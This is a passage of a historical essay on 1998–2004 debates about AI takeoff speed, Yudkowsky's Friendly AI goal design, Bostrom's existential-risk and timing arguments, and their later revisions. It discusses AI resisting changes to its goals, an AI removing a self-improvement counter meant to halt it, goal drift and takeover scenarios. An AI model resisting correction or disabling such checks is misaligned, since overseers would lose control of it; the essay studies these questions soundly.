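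The outcome depends on how reliably each generation passes on the goal. If each has a 99 percent chance of doing so, and no later generation restores the goal once it is lost, the goal has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 99 generations. If each has a 99.9 percent chance, that rises to about 91 percent. People could watch for losses and correct them if each generation took years, but the AIs would have to do this themselves if each took minutes.

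### Hanson's objections of 1998

Members of the Extropians list had already argued about the speed of a takeoff in September 1998, when Robin Hanson led a discussion of Vinge's ideas. Hanson and Max More, whose doubts had prompted *Singularity Analysis*, both disputed Vinge's claim about timing. Vinge answered that computers can run simulations faster than brains, so progress might look vertical to people. If he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. Second would be that people never learn to manage complex software and no Singularity happens.

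Hanson replied that faster processors had not produced faster progress in the past. Economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, but growth hardly changed. When Hal Finney suggested that ideas might soon leave the laboratory faster than society could use them, Hanson said this had long been normal, and that the limit was how fast the economy could absorb change.

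Hanson also examined a passage by Yudkowsky that used the same loop as Worley's FAQ, in which computers design faster computers and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. Hanson objected that more people had come to work on computer hardware without shortening the doubling time, and he doubted that twice as many researchers would halve it.

This objection weakens the argument less than it seems to, because weak feedback would delay the explosion rather than prevent it. If each doubling takes only 20 percent less time than the last, so that the first takes 2 years, the second 1.6 and the third 1.28, the whole series still adds up to 2/(1 − 0.8), or ten years. But if the problems become harder as fast as the designers improve, a possibility close to the one Finney raised in 2000, the doubling time stays the same and growth is only exponential. Damien Sullivan, another list member,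 similarly argued that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why the next step should turn exponential growth into an explosion.

Yudkowsky answered that the passage illustrated positive feedback and was not meant as a technical argument. He gave his own estimate without offering a better derivation. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a suitable AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

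### Preparing for a takeoff that may not come

In September 2000, opinions on the lists still varied widely. On 5 September Finney described a seed AI growing from a coding aid to the level of a dim human, then an ordinary one, then a genius, with people directing its early stages. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that no stage went by too fast. Later that month Leitl called a slow, soft Singularity unlikely. Samantha Atkins replied that it was best to proceed as if the slow one was coming, because people would have to deal with at least that much and might be able to keep some control for longer.

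Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. On 24 October he told the Extropians list that Goertzel seemed to be imagining a friendly AI that slowly became more intelligent while still working within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very fast rise in intelligence was more likely. If he failed, he would settle for Goertzel agreeing that "it makes sense to overdesign for that scenario".

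Broderick predicted that established AI researchers would find such precautions premature, like fitting horse-drawn buggies with windscreens built to withstand the sound barrier, though he said this was not his own view. The next day Yudkowsky compared the joke to an old objection to grey goo, that nanomachines could no more live in the wild than a car could live on tree sap. He said he would start worrying about cars when they could reproduce.

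Yudkowsky (2001) explained the principle more fully in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length paper from June of that year, by distinguishing two meanings of "conservative". A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes half the expected number of drivers, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky argued that someone designing a safe AI should think like the engineer and assume that the AI will rise to superintelligence in weeks or hours, have its own nanotechnology and leave no opportunity to correct a fatal mistake. He also believed that an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, but this part of his argument did not depend on that belief.

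Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on how long it delays the AI. Yudkowsky expected the friendliness work to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI, so it might add about a year to a ten-year project. Suppose each extra year carries a 5 percent risk that the world is destroyed. Suppose also that in a slow takeoff an AI has a 70 percent chance of turning out well, with or without the extra work, while in a fast takeoff it has a 10 percent chance without the work and a 50 percent chance with it. The overall chances of a good outcome are then as follows.

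| Chance of a fast takeoff | No preparation | One year of preparation | Five years of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 66% | 54% |
| 10% | 64% | 65% | 53% |
| 50% | 40% | 57% | 46% |

A year of preparation is worthwhile if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 9 percent, and five years are worthwhile if it is above about 36 percent. So Goertzel could have thought a fast takeoff unlikely and still accepted Yudkowsky's advice, provided the preparation took as little work as Yudkowsky believed. Nobody had done any of that work, so his estimate of a tenth was a guess.

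The bridge comparison also holds only if a design that is safe in a fast takeoff is safe in a slow one. This is doubtful for the danger that worried Goertzel most in 2000, which was evil people using AI. In a slow takeoff, many companies and governments would own AIs, and evil people could use one whose makers never added any friendliness. Yudkowsky imagined an advertising firm's AI refusing to promote cigarettes, but its owner could switch to a more obedient program.

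### How the goal system works

*Creating Friendly AI* departed sharply from Yudkowsky's 1998 advice to leave an AI's goals open. In November 2000 he admitted he had been "somewhat cavalier" about the subject because he had taken objective morality for granted. His new design gives the AI a goal from the start, but makes it treat its understanding of that goal as possibly wrong.

*Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that chooses actions by predicting their results. Yudkowsky called an end that the AI values for its own sake a "supergoal" and a means to that end a "subgoal". Friendliness is the only supergoal, so anything else has value only if the AI predicts that it will lead to friendliness. The AI improves itself, for example, because a more capable friendly AI could do more good later. A harmful plan does not serve friendliness, so it has no value to begin with and does not have to be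 overruled.

Yudkowsky's working definition of friendliness was respect for what people want. The AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and try to fulfil requests. He did not expect programmers to list the right action for every case, so the AI would have to learn from them. It would treat what a programmer told it as evidence and update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new information.

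Yudkowsky worked through an example in which a young AI doubts that curiosity leads to discoveries. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds, and curiosity is useful in 10,000 of them. A programmer says so in 9,000 of those. A programmer mistakenly praises curiosity in only 9 of the 90,000 worlds where it is useless. If the AI hears the praise, it is in one of 9,009 worlds, and curiosity is useful in 9,000 of these. Its confidence that curiosity is useful rises from 10 to 99.9 percent.

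The result depends on the AI assuming that its programmers praise a useless habit in only one case in 10,000. If they did so in one case in 100, the AI's confidence would rise only to 91 percent, and at one in 10, only to 50 percent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the AI's trust in the programmers comes from the programmers themselves. He called this an "unfortunate circularity" but not a fatal one, because the AI can check some of their statements against the world.

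The same method applies to the supergoal. The AI treats friendliness as something outside itself, and treats both its current code and the programmers' statements as evidence of what friendliness is. Correcting its goals therefore helps it pursue friendliness, so it has no reason to resist, whereas an AI with a fixed goal would try to protect that goal from change.

Programmers can also be wrong, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn the reasons behind their moral judgements and use them to find mistakes. It should know that people built it and might have made errors, even in the structure of its goal system. Eventually it should rely only on what nearly all humans share, not the programmers' personal opinions. He expected that when the AI combined everyone's wishes, the selfish ones would cancel out, because each person favours someone different, and the altruistic ones would reinforce each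 other. He concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but called this conclusion "very tentative".

### When to add the safeguards

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to add each feature one stage before the AI would become dangerous without it.

| What the AI can do | What it needs by then |
|---|---|
| Resist changes to its goals, or see a reason to | Uncertainty about its goals, and trust in its programmers as evidence about them |
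| Recognise a crisis in its own philosophy | The ability to question how it came to have its goals |
| Understand its own design | The ability to suspect errors in the goal system itself |
| Think with any real general intelligence | A tested understanding of the reasons behind moral judgements |

Yudkowsky asked less of companies than of the Singularity Institute. He thought a company that seriously expected its AI to surpass humans should keep the structure for friendliness one step ahead of the AI's development, and teach the AI the tenth of the moral content that would provide nine tenths of the benefit. He accepted that a business would not want its data-mining program to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. He wanted the Institute to give its own AI as much friendliness as the AI could use at each stage.

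Yudkowsky wrote that when Douglas Lenat switched on EURISKO, the only protection was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had at least calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The simplest safeguard Yudkowsky proposed was for any self-improving program to count its improvements since a programmer last approved them. A program that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop improving itself and call the programmers when the count reached 50,000. If the count still reached 51,000, it would save its work and shut down.

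The program should check the count after every improvement, because it could improve a lot within an hour. If its rate of improvement started at the normal level and doubled every hour, the counter would stop it after about ten hours. In a slow takeoff, programmers who approved the day's changes each evening would never notice the counter, so the precaution would add almost no burden.

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift. It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, and an AI that understood its own code might remove it as a mistake. A more mature AI would have to agree with the reason for stopping, that growth without outside guidance might make it unfriendly. Even then, he wanted the pause to be short compared with the project's lead over its rivals, because a less careful group might otherwise overtake it.

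### Regulation, relinquishment and the order of technologies

The fear of rivals also shaped the paper's advice on policy. Yudkowsky opposed regulation partly because he thought an inspector could confirm that a project had installed particular features, but could not tell whether its programmers had deceived themselves about their motives. He compared regulation to a law requiring well-organised code, which would produce code that only looked well organised. He thought a review board would help with any leading project less competent than the board itself, but would do more harm to the others. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory.

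He rejected Bill Joy's proposal of relinquishment because, he argued, there was no collective "we" that could give up AI. Computers would keep improving during a ban, putting AI within reach of uncooperative states, then small groups, then a single programmer. He suggested that anyone who thought a worldwide ban possible should first try it on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He also argued that people who cannot accept any risk may reject a definite 20 percent risk of extinction in favor of a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk, because the second option supposedly leaves a 5 percent chance of no risk at all. The total risk of that option is about 86 percent.

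Yudkowsky instead recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding it up. He chose Friendly AI, because a safe AI would do more to reduce the danger of nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger of AI. He also had a newer argument for haste that did not involve nanotechnology. More computing power lets less clever people build an AI, but making it friendly takes as much understanding as before. He therefore thought the best time to create Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough. Once trial and error on huge machines could produce an AI, he thought humanity might survive ten competing projects, but not a hundred.

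The argument gives a good reason to start work on friendliness early, but a weaker reason to launch an AI early, because theory, like computers, can improve with time. If researchers solve the problem during a ten-year delay, the next project needs only to understand and apply their solution. Yudkowsky listed inventing a theory and applying one as separate tasks, but he compared only the difficulty of inventing one with the growth of computing power.

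### Goertzel's praise and his objections

*Creating Friendly AI* opens with an endorsement from Goertzel, who calls it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The endorsement still lists his position at Webmind, which had closed two months earlier. He then started a successor system, Novamente, and by 2002 he had decided that Yudkowsky's goal system would probably not last.

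Goertzel's first objection was that small errors in an AI's judgement could grow. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) told SL4 on 8 March that he could make friendliness the dominant goal in Novamente by adjusting its settings. But if the AI changed itself and became slightly worse at judging what is friendly, it would use that damaged judgement to guide its next change. He argued that a second goal, never to alter its idea of friendliness, would not help much, because the meaning of each concept in such a mind depends on all the others. He thought regular contact with friendly people might keep its concepts close to theirs, but he did not guarantee it.

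Yudkowsky's design includes an answer to Goertzel's objection, since the AI knows that its idea of friendliness may be wrong and looks for evidence to correct it. This works only while the AI can still recognise good evidence, so the objection still applies if the damage affects that ability. Similarly, contact with people helps only while the AI cares what they think.

In May, Goertzel (2002) raised a broader objection in the essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*. He believed that complex minds naturally organise themselves with abstract concepts at the top and concrete ones below. He considered "be good to humans" a concrete value, and an odd one for a nonhuman mind, so he expected a self-improving AI to overturn a value system that put it first. He would put more abstract values at the top, such as creating new patterns, keeping them diverse and preserving useful old ones. Programmers could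 build these in with mathematical definitions, but the AI would have to learn about life, happiness and compassion from experience, with teachers who rewarded it when the people around it were happy.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, answered that Goertzel had confused how concepts are classified with how plans are organised. People's goals usually involve things at a middle level of abstraction, which are easy to picture and act on. He thought friendliness often belonged at that level. If it did not, programmers could keep it stable by connecting it to concrete cases and giving the AI feedback, even with just a yes-or-no button.

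Neither man had a working AI to test these ideas on. Goertzel admitted that no theory could yet estimate how likely the goals were to drift. He thought drift was extremely likely, while Yudkowsky seemed to think the probability was fairly low. But even if Goertzel was right about which values last, his alternative would not protect people, because an AI could create diverse new patterns forever without any humans in existence. Goertzel acknowledged that a superhuman AI might turn entirely to mathematics or astronomical data, and gave the values that mattered to people only "a prayer of survival".

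Goertzel had moved towards Yudkowsky's view on the speed of takeoff. In the same essay he called a hard takeoff plausible and wrote that this alone made the morality of AI more urgent, which was close to the fallback position Yudkowsky had offered him in October 2000. He still did not accept that a fast takeoff was the most likely case, and in 2010 he publicly rejected the Institute's claim that building advanced AI without proof of its safety would very probably end humanity. *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on Hanson's blog, reports that his list of reasons for believing the claim included the view that hard takeoffs are fairly likely.

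### The argument about speed since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which they collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s to help them build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse it had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but they never outpaced the rest of the industry. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought this loop of tools improving tools had been too weak, because better tools did not give Engelbart's team better brains.

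Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide whether one competitor could pull far ahead. This can happen if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if early wins make later ones easier. Leaked information and shared standards keep rivals close together. Hanson thought that information had leaked far more during the spread of farming and industry than when life began, which made him hopeful about the next big change. Yudkowsky added another factor, how quickly a competitor can use its own output to make its next improvement.

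AI systems now help with AI research, but so far their rise has taken longer than the hours or weeks Yudkowsky wanted designers to prepare for. It has happened inside companies that sell AI as a service, much as Goertzel pictured. The slower pace fits both men's forecasts, because Yudkowsky expected the rapid rise to start only once an AI could redesign itself well. After that point, Yudkowsky's series will be the better description if each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, and Finney's bottleneck will be if each takes longer.

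## Nick Bostrom's case for superintelligence before nanotechnology, 2002

While Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about how fast an AI would improve, Nick Bostrom was writing an academic paper on the lists' question of which technology should come first. He presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001 and sent the Extropians list a link to the draft on 12 May (Bostrom 2001). In the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he suggested that the draft might become a white paper for the Institute.

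Bostrom published the finished argument in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, while he was at Yale. The journal was peer-reviewed, but it had begun in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so the argument had not moved far beyond transhumanist circles. Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, Robin Hanson, Mark Gubrud and Bill Joy for comments or conversation, and cited a draft of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI.

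### Existential risks

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with a disaster that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war from which civilisation could recover does not qualify, however terrible. People learned to cope with epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but that approach would not work for existential risks because humanity could not recover from the first disaster and try again.

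Bostrom counted a permanent technological standstill, as well as extinction, as an existential disaster, because humanity would lose most of its potential if it never developed advanced technology. By this definition, Joy's relinquishment would be a disaster if it lasted forever, but a temporary halt would not.

Bostrom listed possible causes of extinction in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. He put grey goo accidents lower, because careful engineers could prevent them. He thought a destructive nanomachine would be easier to build than a defence against it. He also agreed with Gubrud that states with nanotechnology would have strong reasons to arm quickly and strike first.

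The danger from superintelligence was different, since it required only a mistake by well-meaning programmers. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Its fourth place in his ranking understates his concern, because flawed superintelligence also appears in his list of futures in which some advanced civilisation survives but achieves little of what was possible. He gave no separate probabilities for the two technologies, but he thought it would be "misguided" to put the total existential risk below 25 percent.

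### The argument for the order

Bostrom doubted that anyone could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on self-copying machines could be fatal. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, governments would promote vaccines and delay biological weapons. Yudkowsky's "selective support" of 2001 was similar, but it relied on speeding up the favoured technology rather than slowing the rest.

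Bostrom's case for putting superintelligence first has three premises:

- Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point.
- Having superintelligence early would reduce other risks. It could advise on policy, and it would speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive machines and adequate defences.
- Having nanotechnology early would do little to make superintelligence safer.

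The main exception Bostrom allowed was that anyone who thinks superintelligence should come from uploaded people might prefer to develop nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the conclusion more simply. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, and superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of turning out well, in which case it would remove the danger from nanotechnology. The chance of survival is then 50 percent with superintelligence first and 40 percent with nanotechnology first. Building superintelligence first gives better odds whatever the figures, provided its own chance of turning out well is the same in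 either order.

### Testing the premises

The claim that superintelligence is unavoidable relies on Bostrom's doubts about bans. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks those doubts are exaggerated. He compares bans to locks, which are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition, he argues, seems to have stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop.

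Bostrom's paper also gives a reason to question the premise. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted states to restrict assemblers until defences were ready, pressure countries that refused, and attack them as a last resort. Leitl had wanted to destroy laboratories, but Bostrom reserved force for a powerful state or coalition, and suggested compensating the people of the country it attacked. A coalition strong enough to hold back assemblers could perhaps also delay superintelligence, which would be useful even if a permanent ban was impossible. Bostrom did not discuss this possibility.

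Nielsen also doubts that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period. If it helps people design weapons more than defences, it makes matters worse. The premise is more convincing if the first superintelligence has no rivals than if many governments each own one. In 2003, Bostrom considered it quite possible that the first would have no rivals.

The third premise may even be too weak, because nanotechnology could make superintelligence more dangerous. It would produce much faster computers, which would let people build an AI by brute force without understanding it. But Bostrom considered only nanotechnology's direct effect on AI safety. He left out the delay before superintelligence, which researchers could use to learn how to set an AI's goals. A world that survived nanotechnology might also have built inspection systems that it could use for AI.

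In the example above, developing nanotechnology first is better only if the extra years raise the chance of a good superintelligence from 50 percent to more than 62.5 percent. If nanotechnology had a 70 percent chance of destroying humanity, no amount of research could offset that risk. The argument therefore holds if nanotechnology is very dangerous or if extra time achieves little, but Bostrom did not show either. In 1998 he had recognised that a year's delay could be worthwhile if it greatly improved everyone's chance of survival.

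### What Bostrom dropped from Yudkowsky's Plan

Bostrom kept the Plan's order of technologies and its warning about nanotechnological weapons. He dropped the dates, the budget and the proposal that one small project should win the race. He also rejected the advice not to be "picky" about the kind of Singularity. In 2003 he wrote that choosing a superintelligence's top goal was of the utmost importance. He argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately abandon it, because that would make the goal harder to achieve. This argument does not address the accidental damage that worried Goertzel.

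Bostrom's argument gave no dates, so no missed deadline could refute it, but it also lost much of its urgency. If nanotechnology is forty years away, people can spend thirty-five years making superintelligence safe and still develop the two in the order Bostrom wanted. Slowing nanotechnology could also preserve that order. Bostrom nevertheless concluded in a 2003 paper that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He did not explain how much speed to give up for the sake of care. His website now describes the paper as "Some cursory notes; not very in-depth".

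Nielsen suspects that few people today would count building superintelligence as differential technological development. He wonders whether opinion changed because people now hear more about AI risk than about nanotechnology, while around 2002 they heard more about nanotechnology. He also finds the category ambiguous, since a missile shield looks defensive but may tempt its owner to strike first. Even so, he has come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop safer technologies.

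### The cost of a year's delay

Bostrom gave a clearer rule for trading speed against safety in *Astronomical Waste*, which the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published in 2003. He began with an apparent argument for haste. An advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of people around other stars, and every year before it does so, the energy from those stars goes unused.

Bostrom estimated the loss from delay for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. With lifespans of a century, a year's delay would mean about 10^21 fewer lives. Assuming that people were uploaded and so needed far fewer resources, he put the loss at about 10^38 lives per century, or 10^36 a year.

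Bostrom argued that utilitarians who count possible future people equally with living ones should put survival ahead of speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Extinction would lose far more than delay. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses one billionth of its future, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point saves a hundredth. The extra point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause is much shorter, so they should maximise the chance that civilisation survives. In 2002 Bostrom had proposed much the same rule, called "Maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential disaster.

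The rule does not always favour delay. If nanotechnology is about to destroy the world, the fastest route to superintelligence may also be the safest, though speed then matters only for its effect on survival. The title has caused some confusion. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

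The rule also depends on giving possible people full weight. *Existential Risks* had already mentioned the alternative, that a good future has to include the people living now. On that view, the 150,000 deaths a day are part of a continuing disaster, and even a smooth transition eighty years later comes too late for almost everyone alive today. Bostrom left this question open in 2002.

### A change of emphasis in 2014

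In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the problem better by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A "state risk", such as living with nuclear weapons, grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. A "step risk" comes from making a transition, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Launching a superintelligence is largely a step risk. In 2002 he had considered the state risks that superintelligence could end, but not how preparation could reduce the step risk.

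In the book, Bostrom still says that superintelligence could remove other dangers, including asteroids and natural pandemics. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary from March 2015, he thought the risks of waiting were low compared with the risk of the AI transition. He therefore thought that faster computer hardware was probably bad, since it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding. This reversed the earlier emphasis on developing superintelligence "as soon as possible".

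The same summary includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Something seems to stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads across space. A hostile AI that spread across space would be as visible as a civilisation that did, so it is probably not the obstacle. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it may well be a danger that comes before AI, which would make waiting riskier than Bostrom assumed. But as Bostrom noted in 2002, the obstacle may lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life.

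Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used the distinction between the two kinds of risk to calculate when to deploy AGI. In the model, it is best to wait until another year of safety work would no longer improve the odds by more than that year's background danger would reduce them. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and noted that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more risk.

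### The 2026 paper

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people now alive. He now sees ageing and disease, rather than nanotechnology, as the main danger of waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because forgoing superintelligence would not keep anyone alive for long.

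In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97 percent. The limit is this high because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

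That model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, the danger falls as safety work continues, which corrects the main omission in his 2002 case. Waiting reduces the risk of a bad launch, but 2.5 percent of people die each year. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lose as much expected life as it would save.

The table assumes an AI that would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if launched today. The columns for people now alive use Bostrom's formula. Those for humanity's survival use a similar calculation, which is not his, with a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

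| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for people now alive | Risk at launch | Best wait for humanity's survival | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 170 years | 9% |
| 10% | 9 years | 19% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 4 years | 3% | 8 years | 0.1% |

If progress is very slow, people now alive should launch at once, because most would die before the AI became much safer. They need to wait only a few years if progress is fast. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should wait longer in every row, but only if the other dangers are small. If those dangers carried a 5 percent risk of extinction each year, as people who feared nanotechnology might once have thought, the best wait in the middle row would fall from 38 years to about four.

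Bostrom argues that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future or would not risk their present life for a much longer one. Everyone should wait longer if medicine conquers ageing without superintelligence. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system becomes capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test the actual system. He therefore advises going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

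Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive research underground, move it into the military or become a permanent ban. Max More and Yudkowsky had made similar objections to relinquishment. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, but readers took them as a case for speed. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summed up the message as "we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, who had praised *Superintelligence*, called accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

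Much of this disagreement is about whose interests count. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but put it off and might never do it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore addresses a different moral question from *Astronomical Waste* and does not withdraw the earlier paper's rule. The table shows how much the two answers can differ.

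### Huge stakes and invented probabilities

Estimates as large as 10^36 lives are easy to misuse. A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, uses such numbers to revive the case for a race against grey goo. It assumes that the future could contain 10^52 lives and that rushing to build friendly AI has one chance in 10^40 of saving them. Multiplying the two gives an expected trillion lives saved. If an ordinary charity can save a life for $3,000, then by this reasoning humanity should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion.

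The post's author then claims to have at least a one in 10^48 chance of personally building friendly AI within twenty years, for $1 million a year. On those figures, $20 million would save an expected 10,000 lives at $2,000 each, a lower cost per life than the charity's. But nobody could tell a probability of one in 10^48 from one in 10^60, or rule out an equal chance that the money would help build a hostile AI, so the recommendation depends entirely on a number the author made up.

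Another argument in the post is that an infinite future would justify infinite spending. Bostrom had identified a deeper problem with infinite stakes in his paper "Infinite Ethics". As he summarises it, if the universe already contains infinite value, a finite good deed does not change the total, so adding up value gives no reason to prefer any action to another. He found no remedy without serious side effects.

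The best reply to the satire is that the case for taking existential risk seriously depends on neither tiny probabilities nor astronomical populations. Bostrom put the total risk at 25 percent or more in 2002, and thought that even 1 percent would deserve serious attention. Six billion people were then alive, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would have saved 60 million of them on average. But a large risk does not show that a given project reduces it. Yudkowsky's 30 percent for the Sysop was also large, and he admitted that he had made it up.

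The philosopher David Thorstad has raised a more serious objection, which applies even when the probabilities are large. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that only to five, because the later dangers remain. Reducing risk now has astronomical value only if the danger later falls to almost nothing and stays there.

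Bostrom has an answer, since he expects a good superintelligence to cause that fall. But then the size of the stakes and his preferred order of technologies both depend on the same disputed premise, that superintelligence would protect people from all other dangers.

Even if Bostrom is right about the stakes, they don't determine when to build superintelligence. If a good outcome is worth V, the expected value of either hurrying or waiting is V times that course's chance of success. Setting aside the small loss from delay, V cancels out when the two are compared, whether it stands for six billion lives or 10^52. The choice depends on which course is more likely to succeed, and the estimates of those chances were the weakest part of the argument in 2002.

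## How Yudkowsky came to oppose haste

Between 2000 and 2004 Yudkowsky lost confidence that a quickly built AI would turn out well, and with it his main reason for hurrying. He described this change in 2008, but he wrote from memory and warned readers that he was unsure of the order of events. His posts from the time are a better guide to what he believed at each point.

### A default for a mind that finds no morality

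In March 2000 Yudkowsky still held a version of his 1998 argument about objective morality. On 13 March he told den Otter that above some level of intelligence, higher than any living person's, "it becomes possible to see the objectively correct moral decisions". He did not know whether an AI at that level would find motives of its own. His instructions for the Sysop were therefore only "suggestions", a default meant to make people as happy as possible if the AI discovered nothing better to do.

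Yudkowsky had also considered building in a pause. The seed AI would stop before it was smart enough to discover an objective morality. It would then upload everyone and give them a couple of thousand subjective millennia to enjoy themselves, which would take only a few hours of outside time, before continuing. He doubted the plan would work, because an AI unsure whether to pause would reason that it should first become a little smarter to be sure, and he thought that reasoning was correct. He concluded that builders should "maximize Sysop development speed" and switch the Sysop on as soon as they had one.

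That September he took what he called "a bit of time off" from his main design document to write a small companion paper on Friendly AI. It became *Creating Friendly AI*, in which the builders give the AI a goal from the start, so a good outcome depends on their work. His policy advice hardly changed. In the table of contents he posted in April 2001, he marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and selective support of Friendly AI with a plus.

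### The posts of 2002 to 2004

By May 2002 Yudkowsky was warning SL4 against picturing a Friendly AI by analogy to a person or an ordinary algorithm, because such analogies lead engineers to expect "behaviors that are not automatic". In June he said that respect for what people want was still the best model of morality he had, but he no longer thought that choosing the model was the hard part. On 23 June he said the problem was to find a method that would lead any team's AI to that model or a better one, whatever the programmers believed when they started. To do this, the AI would need to understand how people argue about morality.

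Yudkowsky did not yet think a seed AI that took off would normally cause disaster. When Leitl wrote on 9 June that any such AI was "defaulted for Blight", a reference to the hostile Power in a Vinge novel, Yudkowsky disputed the word "defaulted".

On 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky said he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if somebody would pay at least $100 million a year. Nobody was paying enough attention to fund this, he wrote, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". He was still working against a deadline, but it now came from faster computers. In May 2003, he told SL4 that politicians backed by voters "do not have enough humility, in the face of Nature" to survive the Singularity.

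Yudkowsky described his earlier mistake most clearly in a post of 29 December 2004. He was replying to an essay by Justin Corwin, an SL4 member who worked for a small AI company, on how to present the economic value of AI to investors. Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that he had once been "so mistaken" about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He partly blamed his parents and other adults, who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and in arguing against it he had talked himself into the opposite error about AIs.

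Yudkowsky gave up the belief that a superintelligence left to itself would do the right thing, whatever that meant for people. "Inevitable" overstates what he believed by the end, since he had told the Extropians in 1998 that ethical Powers might take humanity apart, and in 2000 he called an AI's motives a coinflip. He now answered "Turn the solar system into paperclips" when Corwin asked what AI was actually likely to do.

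He also told Corwin that his standards for building an AI had changed. He had once expected to throw promising algorithms at the problem. He now thought that friendliness had to be deliberate, which meant using only algorithms whose workings he understood, fitting them into one complete theory, and never letting the AI change itself in ways that were only probably safe. He said this made Friendly AI harder than AI. He had also stopped comparing his project with others: "Being the best counts for absolutely nothing; you have to be adequate".

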